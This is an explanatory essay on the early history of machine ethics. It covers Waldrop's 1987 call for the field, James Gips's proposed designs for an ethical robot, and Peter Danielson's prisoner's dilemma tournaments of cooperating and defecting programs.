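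The argument also bears on the responsibility in Waldrop's title. If a machine will embody values anyway, its programmers cannot excuse a bad result by saying they never meant to give it any, because they could have examined the values they were building in.

### How ranked goals steer a program

Waldrop also published a book on AI that year, *Man-made minds* (1987). Later writers quote two more passages that develop the call for machine ethics, but they cite them only as "Waldrop (1987)", which could mean either the article or the book.

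In one of them, Waldrop wrote that the work of the computer scientist Jaime Carbonell offered a "glimmer" of how computers might make ethical choices. At Yale in the late 1970s, Carbonell had written a program called POLITICS, which interpreted reports of international events as an American conservative or an American liberal might. It represented each ideology largely by a hierarchy of goals, ranked by importance. Waldrop explained that such hierarchies guide a program's reasoning in some directions and not others, and he thought programmers might be able to construct one that embodied ethical concepts.

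A simplified case shows how this could work. A hospital's program answers the telephone, and a patient's brother asks for her test results. The program has three goals, ranked in this order:

1. Protect the patient's life.
2. Keep her medical information private.
3. Help her relatives.

The program can read out the results, refuse, or refuse and offer to pass on a message. It takes the goals in order and, at each one, discards any reply that serves the goal less well than another reply does. The patient's life does not depend on the call, so all three replies remain after the first step. The program then discards reading out the results, because refusing protects privacy better. Offering to pass on a message helps relatives more than a bare refusal does, so the program makes the offer.

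If the programmer swaps the second and third goals, the program reads out the results. The order also affects which facts the program needs. When privacy comes first, it has to check whether the patient has agreed to let her brother know, but when helping relatives comes first, it only has to check that the caller is her brother.

Suppose the patient is unconscious, and her doctors want to know whether she is allergic to a drug they plan to give her. The program may have to tell the brother something about her treatment to get an answer. It will do so under either order, because protecting her life ranks above both other goals. But if it follows the ranking strictly, it will also give up her privacy for a one-in-a-million chance that the brother knows something useful. To prevent this, the programmer has to decide how large a risk to life must be before it overrides privacy, because a simple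 ranking doesn't specify this.

Waldrop recognised that formulating the ethical concepts precisely would be the hard part. Carbonell's program illustrates the difficulty. It uses a goal hierarchy to represent what people with a certain outlook want, whether conservative or liberal. Nothing in the method determines which outlook is right, so a goal hierarchy can give a machine values without ensuring that they are good.

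LaChat had already doubted whether *any* hierarchy of principles could adequately capture moral choice. Ross's eight duties can be strictly ranked in 40,320 ways, and Ross would have rejected all of them. McCulloch went further and denied that a person's values always form a ranking. A defender of Waldrop could answer that a program for one narrow job needs to rank only a few goals, and that people can inspect and correct the ranking. That answer is reasonable for the hospital telephone, but less so for a robot that has to act in many kinds of situations.

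In the other passage, Waldrop compared the computer to a Martian who knows nothing about us. To explain right and wrong to it, we have to examine ideas we normally take for granted. LaChat had reached a similar conclusion from teaching his course, where imagining an artificial person gave people some distance from themselves. Neither thought this benefit depended on succeeding in building the machine.

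Waldrop offered a researcher starting in 1987 a reason to work on machine ethics and a possible way to represent a machine's values. The researcher would still have had to choose the ethical concepts, rank them and find a way to judge the ranking. LaChat's article could have helped with the concepts, and his cases, such as the soldier with the grenade, would have made useful tests.

### Did Waldrop coin the phrase?

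An older version of Wikipedia's *Machine ethics* said that the first use of the term "seems to be" Waldrop's. Later accounts state as fact that he coined it, without producing new evidence. The older wording is safer because it is difficult to prove that nobody had put two such common words together before, particularly in a lecture or a newsletter that no index covers. Waldrop also used the phrase in passing and did not define it in that sentence, so he may not have thought he was naming anything.

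The idea is older than his article. Besides McCulloch and Good, other writers had asked how to apply Asimov's laws to real computers. In the hobbyist magazine Creative Computing (1983), John Lees asked how programmers could instil the First Law in a computer, and whether it should apply to any intelligent computer or only to robots that move. He also asked whether people would have the moral right to impose such laws on another sentient being, a concern close to LaChat's later worry about slavery.

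Thornburg, a columnist for the magazine Compute!, gave a more practical answer in 1983. He pointed out that the home robot B.O.B. stopped about a foot away from people, and treated this as following Asimov's First Law. For the Third Law, he suggested a sensor pointed down at the floor ahead, presumably to keep the robot from falling downstairs. These are sensible safety features, but they cover very little of the laws. B.O.B. could avoid bumping into people without any concept of harm, so it could not recognise other kinds of harm.

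AI researchers had also discussed the moral position of computers at their own conferences. In *Responsible Computers?*, a position paper for the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Wilks (1985) considered how people might blame and punish computers, and how computers might take on social obligations.

Waldrop's article brought together the phrase "machine ethics", an argument for the work and a comparison with Asimov's laws in a magazine that AI researchers read. It appeared in AI Magazine's *Vol. 8 No. 1* (1987), alongside a description of a natural-language program and a report on the exhibits at AAAI's 1986 conference. There is little sign that the phrase caught on there at once. None of the 1987 titles listed in *AI Magazine, Volume 8* on dblp, an index of computer science publications, contains the word "ethics", although an article could discuss the subject without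 using the word in its title. The magazine used "Machine Ethics" as a title in 2007, for an article in which Anderson and Anderson presented it as the name of a field.

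## How did James Gips propose to build an ethical robot?

In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, the computer scientist James Gips (1991) went through the main ethical theories and asked what a robot would need in order to follow each one. Waldrop had called for a theory and practice of machine ethics four years earlier, but hadn't said which ethical theory a programmer should use. Gips described three kinds of robot but built none of them: one would add up people's well-being, another would obey moral rules, and a third might learn good conduct through training.

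Gips, who taught at Boston College, presented the paper at a workshop in Perdido Key, Florida, in May 1991. Dietrich and Downes (1992) report in *The Second International Workshop on Human and Machine Cognition* that the meeting brought together 40 researchers, mainly from computer science, philosophy and psychology. Its theme was "What do androids know, and when do they know it?" An expanded version of the paper became a chapter of *Android epistemology* (1995), a collection edited by Kenneth Ford, Clark Glymour and Patrick Hayes.

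### Why Gips rejected Asimov's laws

Gips wanted to know what the top-level instructions should be for a robot that moves around freely. He dismissed the best-known answer, Asimov's laws, in one sentence: "These are laws for slaves." He set aside the separate problem of how engineers would implement the laws, joking about positronic brains.

Asimov's own story "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) supports the complaint. As Scientific American recounts, bullies order a robot to dismantle himself. The Second Law makes him obey, and he cannot fight them off without breaking the First.

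The word "slaves" may suggest that the laws wrong the robot. That is a claim about the robot's moral standing, and people who think robots could have such standing disagree about what follows from it. The philosopher Petersen, for instance, thinks we could create artificial people with full ethical standing but rejects the view that giving them menial work would be a new form of slavery.

Gips's complaint also holds without any claim about standing. He wanted robots to behave more like equals and more like ethical people, and an ethical person doesn't follow orders from just anyone. Under the Second Law, a robot would read a stranger's letters aloud to anyone who told it to, unless it counted the embarrassment as harm. Good had made the same point when he argued that obedience is not enough to make a machine ethical. But a robot that can refuse cruel orders will also refuse sensible ones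 whenever its judgment is mistaken, a drawback Gips did not discuss.

### The four components of a consequentialist robot

Gips thought that ethics comes down to one question that people answer again and again, which is what to do now. He listed four things a robot would need to answer it as a consequentialist:

1. A way to describe the present situation.
2. A way to generate possible actions.
3. A way to predict the situation that each action would produce.
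4. A way to evaluate how good each of those situations is.

Suppose a robot in an old man's house finds water on the kitchen floor at night. It describes the scene, including the wet floor and the man asleep upstairs. It then lists three possible actions: mopping the floor, waking the man to warn him, or leaving the water until morning. It predicts the result of each. If it mops, the floor will be dry in ten minutes. If it wakes him, he will be safe but tired and annoyed. If it does nothing, he may come down for a drink and fall. The robot scores these predicted situations and carries out the action that leads to the one with the highest score.

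Gips considered only the fourth component ethical, but he acknowledged that predicting the effects of an action is extremely difficult. His division would let a programmer change the robot's ethics by replacing only the evaluation. But a robot with a perfect evaluation can still behave badly if another component fails. It may not detect the water, or it may fail to list mopping as a possible action. The number of options also grows quickly if the robot plans ahead. With ten possible actions at each step, it would have a million six-step plans to compare.

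People can exploit the first component by giving the robot false information. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, a later criticism of the field, argues that researchers had not directly tackled how to give an ethical reasoner correct input. The danger of deceit is greatest when an operator wants the robot to do something unethical. Somebody who cannot alter the robot's values might tell it that a bottle of bleach contains water and ask it to fill a glass for a guest. The robot would then harm the guest while trying to help.

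Gips also wrote as if each action had a single result. The man may or may not come downstairs, so the robot in the kitchen would have to score both possibilities and average the scores, weighted by probability, as Good's principle of expected utility requires.

### Whose well-being counts, and how much?

For the evaluation, Gips proposed a general formula. The score of a situation is:

∑ wᵢpᵢ

Here pᵢ is person i's well-being in the situation, and wᵢ is the weight the robot gives that person. The robot multiplies each person's well-being by the assigned weight and adds up the results.

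The weight the robot gives each person determines what kind of moral agent it is. An egoist gives itself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, which Gips said simplifies the calculations but makes for an unpleasant character. An altruist gives itself 0 and everyone else a positive weight. A utilitarian, or universalist, weights everyone equally. Gips suspected that most people fit none of these types and give more weight to people they know. He asked whether readers would sacrifice a close relative to save two strangers in a distant country.

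A small case shows how much depends on this choice. Action A gives the robot 8 units of well-being, its owner 2 and a stranger 1. Action B gives them 2, 4 and 6. The scores are:

| Scheme | Weights (robot, owner, stranger) | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 1, 0, 0 | 8 | 2 | A |
| Altruist | 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 10 | B |
| Universalist | 1, 1, 1 | 11 | 12 | B |
| Partial to those it knows | 1, 1, 0.5 | 10.5 | 9 | A |

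The robot that halves the stranger's weight makes the same choice as the egoist, although it counts its owner as much as itself. If the other two weights stay at 1, the robot chooses A when the stranger's weight is below 0.8 and B when it is above. The programmer has to enter an exact number, though few people could say whether a stranger should count for 0.75 or 0.85 of a friend.

Even when everyone's well-being has equal weight, the total depends on the units the programmer chooses for each person, as Good had recognised. Gips called this a tremendous problem of measurement.

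The formula also does not define well-being. Jeremy Bentham, who proposed utilitarianism in the late eighteenth century, measured pleasure and pain, while others have preferred happiness or something broader. The formula does not specify who gets a weight either. Gips asked whether to count people in terminal comas, fetuses, whales and robots. Whether robots count affects the result in the table above, because the robot's own 8 units are the only reason to choose A. If robots have no well-being, that figure becomes 0, B scores 10 to A's 3 with equal weights, and a universalist robot always makes the same choices as an altruistic one.

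A common objection to utilitarianism is that it can unjustly make a few people miserable to increase total well-being. Suppose one policy gives three people 10, 10 and −5, and another gives each of them 4. The totals are 15 and 12, so equal weights favour the first policy. Gips mentioned the option of giving more weight to people who are currently worse off. If the third person is already badly off and we double that person's weight, the scores become 10 and 16, which favours the second policy.

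This weighting protects the third person only if they are already badly off. Someone who is doing well before the decision gets a lower weight, and the robot may ruin that person's life to benefit the other two. To prevent this, the weight would have to depend on how people fare after the action, so the robot could no longer set it in advance.

Gips's claim that consequentialist evaluations in general have the form of his weighted sum is too broad. A robot might judge a situation only by how the worst-off person in it fares, as the ambulance program does when it minimises the longest wait. Such a robot would choose to give Ann and Bill 2 each rather than 1 and 9, or 9 and 1. A weighted sum matches the first preference only if Ann's weight is more than seven times Bill's, and the second only if Bill's is more than seven times Ann's, so no fixed weights can match both.

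### Ten rules and their exceptions

Because well-being is so hard to measure, Gips thought that deontological theories offered more hope. He doubted that anyone could easily program Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. He preferred the ten moral rules that the philosopher Bernard Gert had set out in his 1988 book *Morality*:

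1. Don't kill.
2. Don't cause pain.
3. Don't disable.
4. Don't deprive of freedom.
5. Don't deprive of pleasure.
6. Don't deceive.
7. Keep your promise.
8. Don't cheat.
9. Obey the law.
10. Do your duty.

A program could check each possible action against this list and discard any that breaks a rule. It would not have to score everyone's well-being, but it would still have to predict what will happen, since it has to know whether an action will cause pain or leave somebody with a false belief. To follow the last two rules, the robot would also need to know the law and the duties of whatever job it has, which are not on the list.

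The main difficulty arises when every available action breaks a rule. Gips imagined a robot that makes a promise and then realises that keeping it might cause pain. For example, the robot might promise to return a boy's bicycle today, then discover that the brakes have failed and there is no time to mend them. Returning the bicycle risks breaking rule 2, against causing pain, but not returning it breaks rule 7, on keeping promises.

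One response is to treat the rules as what Ross called prima facie duties, which can override one another. The robot may then break its promise even though promises matter, but it still cannot determine which of the two duties is stronger in this case.

Under Gert's test, people may break a rule only if an impartial, rational person could advocate publicly allowing everyone to break it in such a case. If everybody knew that people may delay returning something dangerous, they could rely on promises about as much as before and fewer boys would get hurt, so an impartial person could support this exception. But suppose the robot keeps the bicycle to avoid going out in the rain. If everybody knew that bad weather excuses people from their promises, nobody could rely on a promise in winter, so an impartial person would have good reason to reject this exception.

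Gips thought Gert's test was reasonable but hard to implement. In the bicycle example, the program first has to determine what counts as "such a case", which might mean a bicycle without brakes, any dangerous object or any promise that has become inconvenient. It then has to predict how people in general would behave if they all knew about the exception, which is arguably harder than the consequentialist robot's task of predicting the effects of its own action. Finally, it has to imitate the judgment of an impartial person, and impartial people may disagree. A program that applied the full test would therefore need much of what Gips hoped to avoid by using rules.

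Philosophers also disagree about whether every moral conflict has a solution. Gips raised the possibility of real moral dilemmas, in which a person is obliged to do each of two things but cannot do both. Even if philosophers leave such a case unresolved, a robot holding the bicycle will either return it or not. Its programmer therefore has to choose what it does when the rules give no answer, which could simply be to stop and ask somebody.

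Gips described another dispute that would affect how the program works. Utilitarians sometimes claim that moral rules are only shortcuts that spare people a long calculation. If so, the robot could follow the rules when it is short of time and break them whenever a careful calculation gives a different answer. Deontologists deny that the rules are only shortcuts, and Gips pointed out that the commandment against adultery makes no exception for cases where adultery would produce more pleasure than pain. A deontological robot should not use the calculation to check the rules, because the result could not justify breaking them.

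Anderson and Anderson's later method derives a principle for balancing duties from agreed cases, and does not have to imitate an impartial person. It requires less of the programmer than Gert's test does, but it depends on people agreeing about enough cases.

### Learning virtue by practice

Gips's third option came from virtue ethics, which is about what kind of person to be. Plato and other Greeks named four main virtues (wisdom, courage, temperance and justice) and thought that right actions follow from having them. Aquinas listed seven virtues and Schopenhauer only two. Gips noticed that modern writers often turn virtues back into rules, telling people to act justly instead of being just. A programmer would be tempted to do the same, because an instruction to act justly seems easier to program.

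Gips found an alternative in Aristotle, who held that people can learn intellectual virtues from teachers but acquire moral virtues by practice, so that a person becomes brave by doing brave things. Gips saw a similarity to connectionism, the approach to AI that uses artificial neural networks. A network consists of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. During training, a procedure changes the connections a little each time the network responds to an example incorrectly. Eventually the network may respond correctly to new cases, although nobody has given it a rule. Gips wrote that Aristotle and the connectionists both emphasise perception and training over abstract theory, and he referred readers to the philosopher Paul Churchland, who had written about moral knowledge in these terms.

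Connectionism was a current topic in 1991. According to Dietrich and Downes, a focal point of the workshop was the dispute between traditional AI researchers, connectionists and people who study cognition in its physical setting. But Gips did not describe a network, its inputs or its training examples, so his suggestion remains an analogy.

The analogy has a weak point in training, because a network needs someone to tell it which answers are wrong. Aristotle thought that good lawmakers train citizens in good habits, but that assumes the lawmakers are already good. McCulloch's chess machines did not need such a teacher because their opponents stopped playing, but for the same reason the machines would learn to accept consistent cheating. A robot that learns virtue from examples needs a trainer whose judgment we have some other reason to trust.

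### Saint or adviser?

Gips thought that if one of these designs worked, the robot might be morally better than we are. Utilitarianism demands a great deal of people, since whatever they are doing, they could probably be doing more good. Someone about to eat in a restaurant, for example, could spend the money on feeding starving children instead. Critics have therefore objected that the theory does not suit human psychology. Gips replied that few people live as moral saints, but that "a robot could." A government or a rich philanthropist might build thousands of ethical robots and send them out to help people.

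Gips was not sure we would like the result, and he recalled the proverb about the road to hell. His doubt was reasonable. A robot does not get tired or want an evening off, so the objection from psychology does not apply to it, but the objection from justice still does. People rarely act consistently on a bad moral theory, which limits the damage it can do, but a thousand robots that share one mistaken weight would all keep making the same mistake.

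Gips mentioned in a single sentence that a robot might instead serve best as an adviser that tells people which action would be best and why. Susan Leigh Anderson later recommended ethical advisers as the place to start. An adviser leaves the final decision to a person, who can ignore the advice. However, the objection about human psychology applies here too. If a utilitarian adviser tells its owner to skip every restaurant meal for the rest of his life, he will probably stop asking for its advice. To be useful, the adviser would have to consider which advice people can follow, and an ethical theory that expects people to act like saints does not include that information.

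The third design is also a poor fit for the adviser, because a trained network may classify an action as wrong without being able to give a reason that a person can check. Gert's rules suit an adviser better, because a program that uses them can at least name the rule an action would break.

Gips left open whether a robot that behaves ethically would *be* ethical. He compared this to the philosopher John Searle's question of whether a computer that converses in Chinese understands Chinese. He thought the answer might also depend on free will, but he wondered whether a person's free will differs essentially from a robot's.

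### Does programming a theory expose its gaps?

Gips thought trying to program an ethical theory was worthwhile even if nobody wanted ethical robots, because he hoped the attempt would uncover the theory's assumptions. People have written about ethics for thousands of years, but he thought their systems were often too vague to program. He quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who held that a person does not really understand something until he can teach it to a computer. In 2005, Anderson and Anderson gave a similar reason for working on machine ethics.

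Gips's own paper provides some evidence for this. Most people believe that they may favour their friends and family, which seems clear enough, but a programmer would have to choose a weight for a stranger. Gert's test also seems complete, but it leaves the programmer to decide how broadly to describe the case. Gips could raise these problems without writing any code, by asking what the code would have to contain.

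Still, philosophers had already found the largest gaps without computers. Ross published his account of conflicting duties in 1930, and critics of utilitarianism had noticed that a high total can hide an injustice. A programmer's contribution is more modest, which is to deal with difficulties that an author could leave to the reader's good sense, because a program that reaches one will stop or do something unintended.

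Unfortunately, a programmer can fill a gap in an ethical theory without learning anything. If the theory doesn't specify how much weight to give a stranger, typing 0.5 will make the program run. The theory is still incomplete, and anybody who watches the robot may assume that the number came from it. Programming reveals a gap only to people who keep track of what they had to invent. Knuth's argument is also about writing a procedure down, which someone who trains a neural network does not do. If Gips's virtuous robot had worked, its builders might have understood virtue no better than before.

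Gips also considered learning from people instead of theories. At the time, engineers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into rules. He asked whether an engineer should follow Mother Teresa around, ask why she made each decision and program her reasoning. This might produce rules detailed enough to use, as LaChat's medical diagnostician did. But the engineer would first have to decide that she was an expert on ethics, and people who disagree about ethics will often disagree about whether she is one.

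Gips also hoped that building such systems would teach us to behave more ethically. He gave no argument for this, and Aristotle's account of virtue is a reason to doubt it. If people become just by doing just acts, finding a flaw in a theory of justice will do little to improve them.

### A speculative paper

Gips described his paper as "speculative, to raise questions rather than answer them". He reported no program or experiment, and he did not say which design to build first. He encouraged readers to develop computer systems for ethical reasoning and to begin trying to create ethical robots.

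Gips regarded two other papers at the workshop as first steps in a new field. One, by Jack Adams-Webber and Kenneth Ford, described the first actual computer system of this kind that he had heard of. The other was A. F. Umar Khan's "The Ethics of Autonomous Learning Systems", which he credited with various interesting ideas about designing and implementing ethical systems. Khan's paper directly follows Gips's in *Android epistemology*.

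In a Mediamatic Magazine review titled *Android Epistemology*, Masseling (1998) called two of the book's contributions, on moral consciousness and aesthetic judgment in machines, "slightly substandard", without naming their authors. Later, *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* cited Gips's 1991 paper as the earliest of several works by philosophers and engineers who seriously considered building AI systems that make moral decisions.

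Roboticists took longer to agree that an ethical robot was possible. In Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), Alan Winfield recalled writing two years earlier that robots cannot be ethical. He now thought there was a way to make one that is at least minimally ethical, though he still called it a huge technical challenge.

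## What did Peter Danielson's "artificial morality" show?

Unlike Gips, the philosopher Peter Danielson, of the University of British Columbia, built the robots he wrote about, but only as short computer programs. In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) entered them in tournaments of simple games and reported that moral robots did better than amoral ones. The program he favoured cooperates only with players that would defect if it did not cooperate. It exploits players that cooperate unconditionally, so philosophers disagreed about whether it is moral.

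Danielson modelled the name "artificial morality" on artificial intelligence. In his later encyclopedia article, also titled *Artificial Morality*, he explains that attempts to build intelligent systems had helped cognitive science, and he hoped that building moral agents would help the study of morality in the same way. He wanted to know whether an agent that cares only about its own results has any reason to accept moral limits on its conduct. He started with selfish agents because they are the hardest case, and was not claiming that people are selfish.

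### The prisoner's dilemma

Danielson's main test was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, yet both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Philipps (1994) tells the story behind it in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*. A sheriff holds two robbery suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets a long sentence. If both confess, both get medium sentences. If neither confesses, the court can convict them only of vagrancy, and both get short sentences.

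Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as defecting. With higher numbers for better results, the payoffs are as follows, the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other prisoner cooperates, defecting raises a prisoner's payoff from 2 to 3. If the other defects, it raises the payoff from 0 to 1. Defecting is therefore better in both cases, but if both prisoners reason this way they get 1 each when they could have had 2.

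Agreements that nobody enforces have the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* cites David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Both would gain by helping each other harvest. But once the first farmer's corn is in, he has no selfish reason to help the second. The second farmer foresees this and does not help the first, so both lose their harvests. Letting the players move in turn therefore does not solve the problem.

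### Axelrod's tournaments

Defecting is less attractive if the players will meet again. For *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) invited experts, mainly in game theory, to submit programs that would play the game repeatedly. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Howard (1988) reports that each pair met 200 times in the first tournament and a random number of times in the second, and that each program also played a copy of itself.

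Tit for tat, submitted by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, got the highest total both times. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It can never outscore the opponent it is playing. Against a program that always defects, with the payoffs above, it gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 199, so it finishes with 199 points and the defector with 202. But two copies of tit for tat playing each other get 400 each, while two defectors get only 200 each. If five copies of each program all play one another, every tit for tat finishes with 2,595 points and every defector with 1,810.

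Danielson spent most of a weekend on a strategy he was sure would beat tit for tat, but it failed. According to Philipps, he still refused to call tit for tat's cooperation moral, because a player who cooperates today to keep a profitable partner tomorrow is only pursuing its own interest. Danielson thought a moral agent had to cooperate in a single game with no future gain in view. Philipps thought this too strict, since reciprocity is one of the biological roots of morality. But the single game is the harder test, because tit for tat has no previous move to copy and no later round in which to retaliate.

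### Is it rational to be a cooperator?

Danielson took his approach to the single game from the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that rational people should choose a disposition instead of choosing each act separately. A *straightforward maximiser* takes whichever option is best for them at the time. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people who are disposed to cooperate in return and defects against everyone else. If people can tell which kind they are dealing with, two constrained maximisers get 2 each, while a straightforward maximiser gets only 1 against either kind. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser.

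People cannot read one another's dispositions perfectly, so Gauthier also considered people who are partly readable. Let c be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Suppose two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and a straightforward maximiser manages to exploit one with probability q. In all other meetings both players defect and get 1. With the payoffs above, the average results are:

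- **Constrained maximiser:** 1 + cp − (1 − c)q
- **Straightforward maximiser:** 1 + 2cq

The first is larger when p/q is greater than 1 + 1/c. If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better only if they recognise one another more than three times as often as they are fooled by a cheat. If only a tenth are, the ratio has to be more than eleven. Gauthier's conclusion therefore depends on how well people judge character and on how many others already cooperate.

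Another objection applies even if people are completely transparent. Suppose I have convinced you that I will cooperate, and you have cooperated. I would now gain by defecting, so it is unclear why a rational person would carry out the earlier intention. Orr, reviewing a later collection edited by Danielson, illustrates the dispute with the philosopher Gregory Kavka's "toxin puzzle". A rich and very perceptive woman will pay you a million dollars at midnight if she believes you intend to drink a toxin the next morning that would make you ill for a day. By morning you will already have the money and no reason to drink. Gauthier thought a rational person could form the intention anyway, while Kavka and the philosopher Michael Bratman disagreed.

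Programs avoid much of this difficulty. The program shown to another player is the same one that then makes the move, so its strategy cannot change in between. The designer chooses the program beforehand and can ask which one would do best against a variety of opponents. Danielson asked this question, which is easier to answer than Gauthier's question about what a person should do.

### Four programs in a tournament

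Danielson wrote his players in Prolog, a language whose programs consist largely of logical statements. *Rational Choice for Machines* (1997), a critical notice of his book, quotes his view that Prolog goes a long way towards "that philosophical dream, the automatic argument testing machine". Each player could read the other's program before moving. Danielson's basic players had their principles written in advance, whereas McCulloch's chess machines learned how to behave from their opponents' reactions.

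Four of these principles are enough to follow his argument:

- **Unconditional cooperator:** always cooperate.
- **Unconditional defector:** always defect.
- **Conditional cooperator:** cooperate if the other player would cooperate in return, and otherwise defect. This is Gauthier's constrained maximiser.
- **Reciprocal cooperator:** cooperate if the other player would cooperate in return *and* would defect if you defected. Otherwise defect.

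The last two differ in how they treat an unconditional cooperator. The conditional cooperator cooperates with it, while the reciprocal cooperator defects because the other player will cooperate whatever happens. Philipps compares them to two merchants, one who always sells at a fair price and one who does so only if the buyer bargains.

Suppose each player meets one player of every type, including its own, in a single game. The definitions and the payoffs above give these scores:

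| Player | Against unconditional cooperator | Against unconditional defector | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | **4** |
| Unconditional defector | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **6** |
| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | **7** |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | **8** |

Both conditional types beat the defector, which supports Gauthier's claim that a willingness to cooperate can benefit a player even in a single game. The results in the table depend on two players of the same conditional type managing to cooperate, which is harder to arrange than it looks.

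The reciprocal cooperator leads only because it exploits the unconditional cooperator, getting 3 in the first column while the conditional cooperator gets 2. Without the unconditional cooperator, the two conditional types tie on 5 points and the defector gets 3.

### The "moral monster"

Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster", and Danielson devoted a chapter to the charge. His defence, as Philipps reports it, was that conditional cooperators do harm indirectly, because they support the unconditional cooperators that defectors live off.

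Suppose, for example, that a society consists of 70 per cent unconditional cooperators and 30 per cent conditional ones. Everybody cooperates and gets 2 per game. A defector who arrives gets 3 from each unconditional cooperator and 1 from each conditional one, an average of 2.4, so anyone who copies successful neighbours will start to defect. A reciprocal cooperator who arrives instead averages 2.7 and also attracts imitators. As people stop cooperating unconditionally, a defector's average falls. In a society made up only of conditional and reciprocal cooperators, a defector gets 1 per game while everyone else gets 2.

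This shows that reciprocal cooperators can make a society safer from defectors, but not that their treatment of the unconditional cooperators is right. The argument resembles that of a farmer who kills the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes, an example Philipps took from Gauthier and applied to people. A government that reasoned this way might get rid of careless consumers so that profiteers have nobody to cheat, or expel asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack. He thought such cases showed that the attempt to derive morality from rationality had failed.

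Danielson could reply that conditional cooperators can also do something less brutal, by teaching the unconditional ones to defend themselves. Exploiting unconditional cooperators gives them a reason to change their principle, if they can. But that justifies a loss only to a player who can learn from it, and in the tournament's single games the exploited player simply loses. By ordinary standards, the reciprocal cooperator keeps faith with players who can hurt it and cheats the rest. It deserves credit for restraint, since it could defect against a conditional cooperator that could not read its program, but few people would accept its conduct as the whole of morality.

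Philipps also doubted that the reciprocal cooperator is always more rational, because bargaining takes time. He cited the sociologist Max Weber's observation that American department stores prospered after they replaced haggling with fixed low prices, and that this practice had religious and moral origins. A merchant who charges an ignorant customer a fair price gives up some profit but may save more by avoiding negotiation.

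The reciprocal cooperator's success also depends on whether others punish it. Philipps pointed out that somebody could write a rule that refuses to cooperate with Danielson's. Suppose we add a fifth player that behaves like a conditional cooperator, except that it defects against reciprocal cooperators. The reciprocal cooperator then defects too, since cooperating would gain it nothing. The conditional and reciprocal cooperators now tie on 9 points, and the new player gets 8. If we add two such players, the conditional cooperator wins by 11 points to 10. Each punisher gives up a point whenever it meets a reciprocal cooperator. Still, the example supports Axelrod's theorem that no type of player is best whatever the others are like. According to Orr, another contributor to Danielson's later collection defends this theorem.

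### When two players inspect each other

The simplest way to write a conditional cooperator is to have it run the other player's program and base its move on the result. This works against an unconditional player. But if the other program is also a conditional cooperator, it will run the first program, which will run the second again, and so on, so neither program ever makes a move.

For some pairs of players, the rules don't determine an outcome, which is a worse problem than slowness. If one player copies the other's move and the other does the opposite of the first, no pair of moves satisfies both rules. If both copy, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each satisfy the rules, and nothing in the rules selects one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the game theorist Nigel Howard had earlier avoided such cases by arranging strategies in levels, so that a player could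 respond to the strategy of a player at a lower level, but two players could not each wait for the other. Mutual cooperation is possible at the third level, when one player imitates and the other uses what amounts to Danielson's reciprocal rule. Howard's arrangement does not settle which player should take which role.

Philipps used similar levels to explain the difference between Gauthier and Danielson. Two unconditional moves allow four rules for responding to another player's move, 16 rules for responding to those four, and 65,536 for responding to the 16. Gauthier's conditional cooperator responds to an expected move, while Danielson's reciprocal cooperator responds to a rule. Two of Gauthier's players can cooperate easily, since either can safely go first. Two of Danielson's players reach a stalemate, because each would exploit an opponent that committed itself to cooperating. If the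 stalemate ends in mutual defection, the reciprocal cooperator's total in the table falls from 8 to 7, which is no better than the conditional cooperator's.

Danielson's solution was to have a player examine the other's program without running it. MacDonald, a philosopher at the same university, explains that the player's procedure should mention the other's procedure but not use it. Similarly, a person can tell from a recipe that a dish contains nuts without cooking it. A program that searches only for the text of a conditional principle will finish its search and make its move.

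This method lets a program recognise a copy of itself. In the 1988 article already mentioned, J. V. Howard, of the London School of Economics, imagined a tournament in which each player receives its opponent's program as data. He credited the idea to the game theorist Ken Binmore, and learned just before publication that R. P. McAfee had independently obtained the same result in 1984. Howard's "mirror" program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If five mirrors and five unconditional defectors all play one another once, each mirror gets 13 points and each defector gets 9.

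Howard's program can check whether an opponent's program is identical to it without storing a complete copy of its own text, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. It stores only its first half, as a quotation. It then checks that the opponent's program begins with the quoted words and repeats them as a quotation. Any program that passes both checks is identical to Howard's. Howard printed a working version in BASIC that takes up 37 numbered lines.

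The method is safe but narrow. A mirror program with a few added spaces will cooperate with its own copies but defect against the original, although both follow the same principle. Howard noted that people also divide themselves into groups over tiny differences. He suggested comparing only the part of each program that plays the prisoner's dilemma, so that programs could differ in everything else. Danielson's conditional cooperator was more flexible than the mirror because it also cooperated with unconditional cooperators. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it could not be sensibly paired with every possible program. This limitation is unavoidable because Alan Turing's work on computation implies that no procedure can predict every program's behavior from its text.

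In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed games of this sort in general, using a concept he called "program equilibrium". A pair of programs is in equilibrium if neither programmer could do better by submitting a different program. Two mirrors satisfy this condition in the prisoner's dilemma, because a mirror defects against any other program, which then gets at most 1 instead of the 2 a mirror would get.

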